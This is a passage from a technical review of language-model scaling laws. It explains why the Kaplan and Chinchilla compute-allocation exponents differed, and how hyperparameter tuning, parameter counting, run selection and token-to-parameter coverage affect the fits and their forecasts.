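The 39 percent figure also depends on the formula and on treating each task separately. Gadre and colleagues could predict the average over many tasks, but left individual tasks to future work. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate instead of using a fixed formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard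 S-shaped curve.

None of this helps much when every small model scores near zero, a more extreme version of the problem with MRPC. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier by giving the models part of the solution or by letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. They then fitted accuracy to compute C and the amount of help H together, roughly as

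accuracy = σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃),

where σ is an S-shaped curve, the three β's are fitted constants, and the full version adds adjustable upper and lower limits. Because help and compute have similar effects, small models with hints reveal the part of the curve that larger models will reach without them. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Across several model families and three difficult tests, this cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

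In one case, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how a model trained with 10^23 operations would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9 percent, and the forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 100 times more compute to the fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

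## Why Kaplan and Chinchilla reached different exponents

The best-documented case of training settings distorting a scaling law comes from pretraining. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows almost as fast as the compute budget. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows only with the square root of the budget, a result often called the Chinchilla law.

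| Scaling law | Allocation exponent | Model growth for 100 times more compute | Token growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, as measured | 0.88 | 58 times | 1.7 times |
| Kaplan, adjusted for batch size | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |

Kaplan and colleagues recommended the adjusted version. At Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9×10^23 operations, it calls for a model with roughly 820 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for only 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives this model a loss of 2.05 nats, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a model of the optimal size would reach 2.05 nats with about a twelfth of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also expresses the difference between the two rules as a multiplier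 on compute.

### The two experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on web pages linked from Reddit. Most runs took 250,000 updates of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, with a warmup of 3,000 updates and then a cosine decay to zero. For smaller budgets, the team used the losses the models had reached partway through these runs.

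They knew that this batch was too large for much of the training. Beyond a certain batch size, which they called critical, extra tokens make the gradient more exact but hardly speed up learning. They estimated the critical size as 2×10^8/L^(1/0.21) tokens, which is about 94,000 at a loss L of 5 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. It changes during a run, which is why they didn't simply train at it. Instead, they calculated how much compute each result would have needed with a very small batch:

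C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit),

where B is the actual batch size and B_crit the critical one. This divides the compute by 6.6 at a loss of 5 nats but only by 1.5 at 3 nats. The small budgets shrink most, so the same growth in model size is spread over a wider range of compute, and the exponent falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues used larger models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each of 1,500 compute levels gave 0.50. IsoFLOP curves at nine budgets gave 0.49, and the fitted formula for L(N,D) gave 0.46. The fitting procedure probably affected the last figure, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) both got 0.51 from the same data.

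The Chinchilla team also tested the two laws against each other. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their own law gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla then scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute.

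These comparisons favored the newer law but did not explain why the older one was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the learning-rate schedule. A model stopped after 10 billion tokens of a 131-billion-token schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than it would be under a schedule made for 10 billion tokens, and short runs look less effective than they are. The team showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. They had also seen a slight bend in the relationship between compute and the best model size, which is another possible cause because it can make a fit to small models differ from a fit to large ones.

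### One experiment, corrected step by step

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce Kaplan's exponent and then remove its causes one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. Their twelve compute budgets ran from 1.25×10^16 to 2.56×10^19 operations, each double the last. At each budget they drew an IsoFLOP curve through the losses and found its lowest point, which marks the best model size for that budget. They repeated this with random noise added to the losses to estimate how far the lowest point might move. They then fitted a power law to the twelve best sizes.

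The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each row includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row omits the cosine decay. The final column extends each fit to Chinchilla's compute budget, using the values from the conference version of Porian and colleagues' paper.

| Experiment | Allocation exponent (95% interval) | R² | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
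|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup reproduced | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.999 | 8–1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.998 | 9–232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.993 | 7–50 | 292 billion |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.998 | 10–39 | 183 billion |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 set for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.997 | 14–16 | 77 billion |

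The same steps on OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, gave exponents of 0.864, 0.699, 0.603, 0.574 and 0.518. The settings carried over well to this second dataset, even though the team had tuned them only on RefinedWeb.

### The last layer

A language model begins with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with a layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer is a full matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. They also left out the last layer's compute. Porian and colleagues suggest they did so because the embedding table and the last layer shared parameters in Kaplan's models.

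With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the last layer holds 94 percent of the parameters in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8 percent in their largest. The smallest compute budget appears to be enough to train the 5M model on 6.3 billion tokens if the last layer's compute is ignored, but it is enough for only 0.4 billion when that compute is included. For the largest model, the two token counts differ by less than a tenth.

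Leaving the last layer out of the compute count makes tiny models appear to use much less compute than they do. This shifts the lowest points of the small-budget loss curves toward those models, so the best model size seems to start very low and grow quickly with compute. Counting the layer lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706. Hyperparameter tuning would not have fixed this error, because it came from how compute was counted.

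### The warmup

Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 5M-parameter model trains on about 100 million tokens, a fifteenth of the warmup, while the 901M model trains on 18 billion, more than eleven times the warmup.

A fixed warmup raises the exponent by moving the low point of the small-budget curves toward smaller models. At the smallest budget, a 37-million-parameter model gets 107 updates, and its learning rate reaches 4 percent of the intended peak before training ends. A 5-million-parameter model at the same budget gets 768 updates and reaches 26 percent. At the largest budget, a 455-million-parameter model completes the warmup in the first 17 percent of its run, so the distortion is small.

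Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.602. The exact length mattered little when they trained a 108M-parameter model on 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups from a quarter of the new length to eight times it gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546. A warmup sixteen times as long, about the length of Kaplan's, raised the loss to 3.586. That increase of 0.05 nats is small compared with the 0.5 nats by which shortening the warmup lowered the loss at the smallest budgets.

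### Learning-rate decay

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation could now be tested directly. None of the best runs in Porian and colleagues' experiment used more than 10 billion tokens. At that point, a cosine schedule meant for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so the runs in effect used a constant rate.

Giving every run its own full cosine decay lowered the loss substantially but changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The best model size depends on how models compare at the same compute budget, so if decay helps all of them by about the same amount, the whole IsoFLOP curve drops and its minimum barely moves. The final experiment gave an exponent of 0.497 with no decay, so matching the schedule to the run isn't necessary to get Hoffmann's exponent.

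Leaving out the decay also saves compute, because one run with a constant learning rate gives a valid loss at every budget it passes through, while a cosine schedule needs a separate run for each budget. Using the cosine schedule roughly doubled the compute for the experiment.

### Batch size, learning rate and β2

Until the last step, every model used a learning rate of 0.003, a batch size of 524,288 tokens and a β2 of 0.95. Porian and colleagues then ran a sweep on small models, fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size, and used them to set each model's values. The table shows some of these values, along with the number of updates in a run of 20 tokens per parameter.

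| Model size | Tuned learning rate | Tuned batch (tokens) | Tuned β2 | Updates, fixed batch | Updates, tuned batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.013 | 40,960 | 0.99 | 197 | 2,500 |
| 108M | 0.0047 | 327,680 | 0.99 | 4,100 | 6,600 |
| 220M | 0.0038 | 524,288 | 0.95 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 901M | 0.0024 | 1,310,720 | 0.95 | 34,400 | 13,800 |

The smallest model gets fewer updates with the fixed batch, and more exact gradients can't make up for that loss. At a fixed batch size, getting more updates from a small budget requires training on more tokens, which means choosing a smaller model. The large batch therefore shifts the low point of the curve toward smaller models, as the long warmup does.

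The fixed settings were almost right for the 220M model. For the 5M model, the batch was 13 times too large and the learning rate four times too low. The small models did worse partly because they were far from the size that the settings suited, as in Ivgi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. But when Porian and colleagues varied the settings at each size, they also found that small models were more sensitive to the learning rate. For the 901M model, cutting the tuned learning rate to a quarter raised the loss by 0.02 nats, and quadrupling it raised the loss by 0.05 nats.

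Tuning lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497, but the best model sizes changed only modestly within the tested range. According to the two fits, the best size rose from about 7 to 12 million parameters at the smallest budget and fell from about 690 to 520 million at the largest. The shortage of updates explains the increase at the smallest budget. The decrease at the largest is smaller than the step between neighboring model sizes in the experiment, so it may be partly noise. At Chinchilla's budget, 23,000 times the largest one tested, extrapolating the fits gives 292 billion parameters without tuning and 77 billion with it.

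In the sweep, Porian and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on models of seven sizes, up to 220 million parameters. Finding the settings took 642 runs and 2.04×10^20 operations, more than the 1.54×10^20 used to measure the exponent in a complete scaling experiment with a constant learning rate. In hindsight, they thought that models up to 57 million parameters and a simple rule for β2 would have given similar settings with 1.44×10^19 operations, about a fourteenth as many.

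This method may be circular. The sweep trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's law recommends, so the chosen settings might favor that ratio and bias the results toward the law. To check for this, Porian and colleagues used losses recorded earlier in the same runs to estimate what ideal tuning at other ratios would have achieved. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. This is reassuring, though the check covered only the eight smallest budgets and required extrapolation for ratios above 20.

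### Straight lines with the wrong slope

The untuned experiments produced lines just as straight as the fully tuned one. The reproduction of Kaplan's setup has the highest R² in the table, 0.999, compared with 0.997 for the fully tuned experiment, but its exponent is the farthest from 0.5. The exponent's 95 percent interval is narrow, from 0.82 to 0.85, so the usual measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal the lack of tuning either.

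As in the invented example, errors that change smoothly with model size changed the line's slope without scattering the points. The last layer's share of the parameters and warmup's share of the training run both fall steadily as models grow. The lowest R², 0.993, came after two of the three errors had been corrected. Judging the experiments only by how straight the line was would have favored the original setup.

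The loss curves could hide the errors in Kaplan's setup. The long warmup and large batch size made the losses at small budgets too high, while leaving out the last layer made the compute count too low. These errors nearly canceled, so the curve of best loss against compute almost matched the one from the fully corrected setup.

The experiments differed more in how well their losses could be extrapolated. For each experiment, Porian and colleagues fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to the best losses at smaller compute budgets, then used it to predict the losses at larger ones. The predictions were good only for the tuned experiment. Shortening the warmup and tuning the hyperparameters had each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute but hardly at all at high compute. Without these corrections, the loss fell partly because the settings became less harmful as compute increased.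 They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen hyperparameters.

They then trained the 901M model with about 8×10^19 operations, three times the largest budget in the earlier experiments. It reached a loss of 2.943 nats, which they judged to fit the predicted trend. Their fitted formula, L = 128.93·C^(−0.106) + 2.01, gives about 3.0 nats at that budget, roughly 2 percent too high.

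The success provides little evidence about much larger models, because the estimate of the irreducible loss was unstable. Adding one more of the existing measurements to the fit lowered the estimate from 2.01 to 1.78, and adding another lowered it to 1.68. All three curves pass close to the 901M model's loss but level off at very different values.

### Parameter counting as the main cause

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argued instead that Kaplan's adjusted exponent follows almost entirely from leaving out embedding parameters while studying small models. Their main argument needed no new training runs. They assumed Hoffmann's law was correct and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen when counting only non-embedding parameters.

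If width and depth grow together, most of a transformer's parameters grow with the cube of its width, but its embedding parameters grow only with the width itself. The total is therefore about

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3),

where N leaves out embeddings and ω is a constant, about 47,500 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. Below roughly 10 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up more than half of the total.

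For very small models the second term dominates, so N_total grows only as the cube root of N. The penalty for a finite model, A/N_total^α, then falls as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 changes the allocation exponent from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). Pearce and Song used α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that refitted Hoffmann's data. These constants give an exponent of 0.51 for large models and 0.76 for very small ones.

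The true relationship is a curve, but over a limited range it can look like a power law. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, about the range Kaplan and colleagues had used. They fitted a single power law to the results and got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants, compared with Kaplan's adjusted value of 0.73.

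A similar calculation explains much of the disagreement about the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with no irreducible loss and reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057). In Hoffmann's law, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155) or C^(−0.178), depending on the constants. Pearce and Song got exponents between −0.069 and −0.066 when they applied Kaplan's parameter count, model sizes and formula to data simulated from Hoffmann's law.

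They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an allocation exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. They then varied the training method, counting all parameters each time:

| Training method | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.001 for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each size, no decay | 0.49 |
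| Best learning rate for each size, one cosine decay | 0.46 |
| Best learning rate for each size, separate cosine runs for six durations | 0.49 |

Pearce and Song emphasize that these differences are smaller than the effect of how parameters are counted. But a shared learning rate still raised the exponent by 0.09, about as much as untuned settings did in Porian and colleagues' larger study. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because the experiment used only five tiny models and four candidate learning rates. The two runs with cosine decay also support Porian and colleagues' conclusion that the schedule wasn't the main problem. Using separate schedules for different durations raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

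Both papers find that the parameter count matters, but they differ on how much of the gap it explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the count alone produces an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, so the warmup isn't needed to explain the gap. Porian and colleagues needed both the wrong count and the long warmup to reach 0.717 with tuned settings. This difference may be partly due to the range of model sizes. The simulation goes down to 790 parameters, where embeddings are nearly the whole model, while Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 331,000 parameters, not counting its last layer. The simulation also relies on a formula fitted to models with at least tens of millions of parameters, and nobody has shown that it holds for models with a few thousand.

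Porian and colleagues add that Pearce and Song's account explains the adjusted exponent of 0.73 but not the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The oversized batch is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference, since Kaplan's team got from 0.88 to 0.73 by correcting for it.

### How much of the gap is tuning

In Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments, the exponent fell by 0.338. Counting the last layer accounts for 0.129 of this, shortening the warmup for 0.104, and tuning batch size, learning rate and β2 for 0.105. The last figure comes from comparing the tuned experiment with the one before cosine decay was added, because neither used a matched decay. Tuning these three settings explains 31 percent of the gap. Warmup length is also a hyperparameter, and including it raises the share to 62 percent.

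How much each correction contributes depends somewhat on the order in which they are applied. When Porian and colleagues tuned the three settings but kept the wrong count and the long warmup, the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.717, so tuning contributed 0.118 instead of 0.105.

That experiment also shows why tuning matters less for the published recommendation. Its result is close to the adjusted 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues, which suggests that their calculation had already made most of the correction that tuning the batch size would have made. The last layer and the warmup account for the rest of the drop to 0.50. Batch size, learning rate and β2 therefore explain about a third of the gap between 0.88 and 0.50, but little of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50, the two exponents that people used to plan large models.

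These shares come from Porian and colleagues' reproduction, which differed from the original. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate as models grew. Their rule of thumb gives about 0.0011 at 5 million parameters and 0.0004 at 900 million, while the reproduction used 0.003 throughout. The reproduction also used a newer architecture, and its raw exponent was 0.835 or 0.864, depending on the dataset, instead of 0.88. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, still accepts that the three causes explain the original discrepancy.

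The choice of data can change the exponent about as much as tuning does. Czech and colleagues list three values from DeepSeek, whose researchers did tune their hyperparameters: 0.450 on an early version of the company's data, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed the differences to data quality. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text because the dataset is small. An exponent of 0.58 therefore does not show that an experiment was badly tuned.

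An exponent near 0.5 also doesn't require tuning at every size. Hoffmann and colleagues found one using learning rates based on earlier work and rules of thumb, which ranged only from 0.0002 for their smallest models to 0.000125 for their largest. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters. At that scale, the last layer is a small part of the model, a fixed warmup is a small part of the run, and the loss is less sensitive to hyperparameters. Porian and colleagues needed careful tuning to get the same exponent from models of 5 to 901 million parameters, but their largest compute budget was less than a hundredth of Hoffmann's.

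## How search effort decides whether a scaling law is visible in small models

Porian and colleagues got Hoffmann's exponent from small models only after hundreds of tuning runs. A simpler precaution is to leave very small models out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey by Li and colleagues for the view that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable, but they argue that the real problem is too little tuning.

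Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to Hoffmann's runs, Porian's runs and their own. When they kept only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed greatly. Poor tuning may have contributed to this change in their own runs. They chose among eight learning rates and held the other training settings fixed. Each batch had about 1.05 million tokens, three times what Porian and colleagues used for a 108M model. The shortest runs of the 12M model lasted 100 updates, half of which were warmup.

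More tuning would not have fixed every problem, though, because the law also changed when Li and colleagues changed only the curve-fitting method. On their own data, running the fitting algorithm from all 4,500 starting points gave the law farthest from Hoffmann's, while running it from only the most promising point gave the closest. Readers can rarely separate the effects of tuning and curve fitting from what is published. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 40 describe how the models were trained, 28 describe the curve fitting and 19 include analysis code.

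### The experiment

Lourie and colleagues trained models built like Llama, Meta's family of language models, on educational web pages. The models come in seven sizes, each double the one before, from about 4 million to 268 million parameters. These counts leave out the embedding table but include the last layer and an allowance for the compute used by attention, which makes the compute formula C = 6ND exact. By this count, the last layer accounts for 93 percent of the smallest model and 19 percent of the largest. In the "4M" model, the layers between the embedding table and the last layer hold about 100,000 parameters.

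The team drew seven settings at random for each configuration:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Batch size | 65,536 to 4.2 million tokens |
| Warmup | 0.1 to 12.5 percent of the run |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 1 |
| AdamW's β1 (how far back its average of gradients reaches) | 0.7 to 0.999 |
| AdamW's β2 | 0.9 to 0.9999 |
| A constant in the encoding of word positions | 1,024 to about 1 million |

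They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at 67M and at 134M, and 64 at 268M.

After warmup, each run kept a constant learning rate until it had used 32 tokens per parameter. The team saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model) at equal intervals. They then trained each copy for 25 percent more updates while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. Each configuration therefore gave losses for eight amounts of data. The team dropped the losses for the two smallest amounts because they fitted the law poorly.

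They fitted the usual formula to the lowest loss at each combination of model size and amount of data, using only the 4M to 34M models. They used the 67M and 134M models to choose among methods and kept the 268M models for the final test. They measured loss in bits per character, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. An English token averages four or five characters, so 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token.

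### What 4, 16, 64 and 256 configurations reveal

Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, and they still couldn't estimate one reliably with 16. With 64, a law was clearly visible but its forecasts were weak. It was accurate only with 256. They tested all four fits against the same targets, the best losses from the entire search.

With the whole search, the forecast at 268M parameters was typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character, or roughly 0.014 nats per token. This is less than the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues expected from changing only the random seed. The forecast covered an eightfold increase in size and a 64-fold increase in compute, so models with a few million parameters can evidently support a useful scaling law.

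The team also counted how many configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9 percent at 4M and 28.1 percent at 134M. These shares give the chance that a random search finds no such configuration:

| Configurations tried | Chance of finding none at 4M | Chance of finding none at 134M |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
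| 256 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

After trying four hyperparameter settings, the best loss for a 4M model will probably be more than 0.1 bits above the tuned frontier, but it may be closer by luck. The best losses at neighboring sizes then lie at irregular distances above the frontier and don't form a curve.

These haphazard errors, which come from too little random search, can hide a scaling law. The errors in Kaplan's setup changed smoothly instead, producing a straight line with the wrong slope. A fixed recipe can produce a clear but wrong law like this without any search.

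The figure of 256 also depends on the ranges searched. The learning rate alone spans a factor of 10,000. If the good values span a factor of four, a random draw lands among them only 15 percent of the time, before the other six settings are considered. Researchers usually start from values that worked for someone else and search a small grid around them. Porian and colleagues used about 90 runs per size, and Gadre and colleagues forecast a 1.4-billion-parameter model from five runs after a broad search at 20 tokens per parameter. So 256 is better read as what a nearly blind search requires than as a minimum for every study.

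Lourie and colleagues show one fit for each amount of search, so their results don't show how often 16 or 64 configurations would be enough. The comparison could be repeated without new training, since their 867 runs at 4M could supply more than 200 separate samples of four.

Even the blind search is feasible at these sizes. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34M or 65,536 at 4M. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four fitted sizes takes about a third of the compute of that one large run, and three quarters of the search's compute goes to the 34M models.

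### Are the small models really more sensitive?

Lourie and colleagues take the rise from 7.9 to 28.1 percent as evidence that sensitivity to hyperparameters fades with scale. They also compared the best loss with the 25th-percentile loss, which the best quarter of configurations reach. The gap shrank only slightly when they enlarged a model but kept training short, or trained a small model for longer. It collapsed when they increased model size or training length while the other was already large, so the change seems to depend on parameters and data together. Their estimate of the effective number of hyperparameters also fell with model size.

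The larger sizes had fewer runs, but this hardly affects the comparison. With 128 runs, the sampling error on 28.1 percent is about four percentage points. A search with fewer runs may also miss the true minimum, which would make the other runs look closer to it than they are. But about 36 of the 128 runs at 134M fell inside the 0.1-bit window, so the lowest of them was probably within a few thousandths of a bit of the minimum.

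The fixed width of the window is a bigger problem, because losses shrink as models grow. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best settings. If two settings matter, the area in which the loss is within a given amount of the minimum is proportional to that amount. Suppose that the same mistake raises the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, and so adds less to the loss of a larger model. Between 4M and 134M, parameters and tokens both grow 32-fold, and Hoffmann's exponents imply that the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. The share of configurations inside the window would then rise by the same factor, from 7.9 percent to between 21 and 26 percent.

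Most of the observed rise could therefore occur without any change in percentage sensitivity. If only one setting matters, the share grows with the square root of the factor and reaches just 13 or 14 percent, so a real change in sensitivity would have to explain more of the rise. The distinction matters for scaling laws because a tuning gap of the same percentage at every size does not change the loss exponent.

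The search ranges also favored the larger models. A 4M model training on 134 million tokens gets 2,048 updates with the smallest batch and only 32 with the largest. A 268M model gets 2,048 updates even with the largest. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size of 524,288 tokens for a 220M model, which is the middle of the search range. For a 5M model they chose 40,960, which is below the bottom of the range. Small models may have had fewer good configurations because the range was centered on values that suit larger ones. If Porian's batch sizes carry over to these models, even 867 tries left the 4M model slightly above its tuned frontier.

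Lourie and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tried to describe the whole loss surface with one formula, in which poor settings raise the reducible loss by some percentage. A version with the same best settings and the same sensitivity at every size had a mean squared error of 0.0100 at 268M. Letting the best settings change with scale cut the error to 0.0066, while letting the sensitivity change raised it to 0.0108. They caution that this ranking depends on details of the fitting, but it supports the idea that the best settings change more than the idea that percentage sensitivity falls.

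A smaller model seems to need a longer search over the same range to get within a given number of bits of its best loss. It is less clear from this experiment whether a smaller model is also more sensitive to equal departures from its own best settings, though Porian and colleagues found this for the learning rate.

### Tuning against the other ingredients

Lourie and colleagues also claim that tuning matters more than any other ingredient of a scaling law. To test the other ingredients, they started with the best run at each size and no learning-rate decay, then refined the method. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data cut the mean squared error at 268M by 50 percent. Decaying the learning rate cut it by 98 percent. Forcing α and β to be equal made forecasts slightly better at 268M but worse at 67M and 134M.

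A 98 percent cut in squared error makes the typical error about seven times smaller. The final error was 0.0045 bits per character, so the forecast without decay was off by roughly 0.03. Decay therefore had a large effect, although the team calls it a refinement.

They rank tuning first because a recognizable law remains without decay, whereas no law can be fitted with only 4 or 16 configurations. This describes their results fairly, but it compares an ordinary omission with an extreme one. Many researchers have fitted laws to runs without decay, and hardly anyone chooses settings by drawing four at random from such wide ranges. A fairer ranking would weaken each ingredient by about as much as researchers do in practice. The decay schedule is also a training setting, so a broad definition of tuning could include its benefit.

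Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run barely changed the allocation exponent. The two results are compatible because one concerns the loss of a larger model and the other concerns how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens. Similarly, several laws can predict losses well but imply different optimal model sizes. This may explain why Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, although counting the last layer's compute moved Porian's allocation exponent by 0.129.

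### The choice of runs

The selection of runs can affect the allocation exponent more than the learning rate does. In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints from 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and widely varying widths and depths. They trained every model on 350 billion tokens and set its learning rate by a rule based on width and depth. They estimated the allocation exponent in two ways, from the models with the lowest loss at each level of compute and from the fitted formula for L(N,D).

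| Runs in the fit | Exponent from lowest losses | Exponent from fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Learning rate decayed to zero | 0.597 | 0.699 |

McLeish and colleagues compare every row with the first, but the second row is a better baseline for the half-rate runs, which lasted only 100 billion tokens. Compared with the second row, halving the learning rate changed the value in the first column by 0.014 rather than 0.055. By the same reasoning, decay changed the exponent by about 0.10 rather than 0.14. Using only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens changed it by 0.34.

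That last change occurs because, after 120 billion tokens, every model is well past the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. Even the largest models, with about 2 billion parameters, have seen at least 60. At any given budget, the best remaining model is therefore the largest one that has already passed 120 billion tokens. Its size grows in direct proportion to compute, which pulls the exponent toward 1. Li and colleagues saw a related effect when they fitted laws only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, or only to runs with at least 22. At large budgets, laws fitted to the lower ratios recommended a low ratio, and laws fitted to the higher ratios recommended a high one.

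*Gemstones* is weaker evidence against the importance of tuning than the table suggests. Halving the learning rate of every model may raise all the losses by similar proportions, which would leave the exponent unchanged. The smallest models had 50 million parameters, so *Gemstones* could not test what happens at 4 million. The fitted formula also predicted losses well even though the exponents disagreed. When McLeish and colleagues fitted it to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, its average error on the larger ones was 0.63 percent.

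A narrow range of tokens per parameter causes trouble in much smaller models too. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined what happens when every run uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs now determine only the sum in parentheses, not A and B separately. For example, if α = 0.3 and k = 20, A = 400 with B = 400 gives the same losses as A = 300 with B = 646. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts a reducible loss 10 percent lower. When α and β are close but not equal, the runs can in principle determine A and B separately, but small errors in the losses produce large errors in both.

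Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models, and in the main comparison, with 5 to 77 million parameters, they fitted four kinds of scaling law on five collections of text. Designs in which tokens did not rise in fixed proportion to parameters gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3 percent of comparisons. Their test for whether a set of ratios is varied enough needs only the ratios and a rough value of β:

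variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + average of k^(−2β))²/κ.

Here κ is the largest condition number tolerated, set to 100. The condition number measures how much more precisely the data determine the best-determined combination of A and B than the worst-determined one. Of 24 published designs screened, 11 passed, including Hoffmann's.

Lourie and colleagues' design would fail the test. After they dropped the two shortest runs, their ratios ran from 15 to 40 tokens per parameter, counting the extra training during decay. With β = 0.28, the variance is 0.0015, below the required 0.0135. Kricheli and colleagues say that most failures leave the split between the effects of parameters and data weakly determined but don't make the fit unusable. The accurate forecast at 268M is consistent with this, because the 268M models used the same ratios as the small ones. The forecast shows that the law predicts losses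 for similarly proportioned runs, but it doesn't test how well the law would divide a large budget between parameters and tokens. Li and colleagues found small models unreliable on that question.

### Why long forecasts fail even after tuning

Forecasts for much larger models are also unreliable, because they depend mostly on the irreducible loss, which varied wildly between Lourie and colleagues' samples of 128 runs per size. An invented example shows how very different values can fit nearly the same data. Two laws, in bits per character, agree at 4M and 34M:

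| Model size | E = 0.60, loss exponent 0.15 | E = 0.80, loss exponent 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 8M | 1.411 | 1.408 |
| 17M | 1.331 | 1.328 |
| 34M | 1.259 | 1.259 |
| 268M | 1.082 | 1.101 |
| 69B | 0.810 | 0.897 |

Within the fitted range, the laws differ by at most about 0.003 bits. At 69 billion parameters they differ by 0.09 bits, or almost 0.3 nats per token, and the difference keeps growing toward 0.20 bits.

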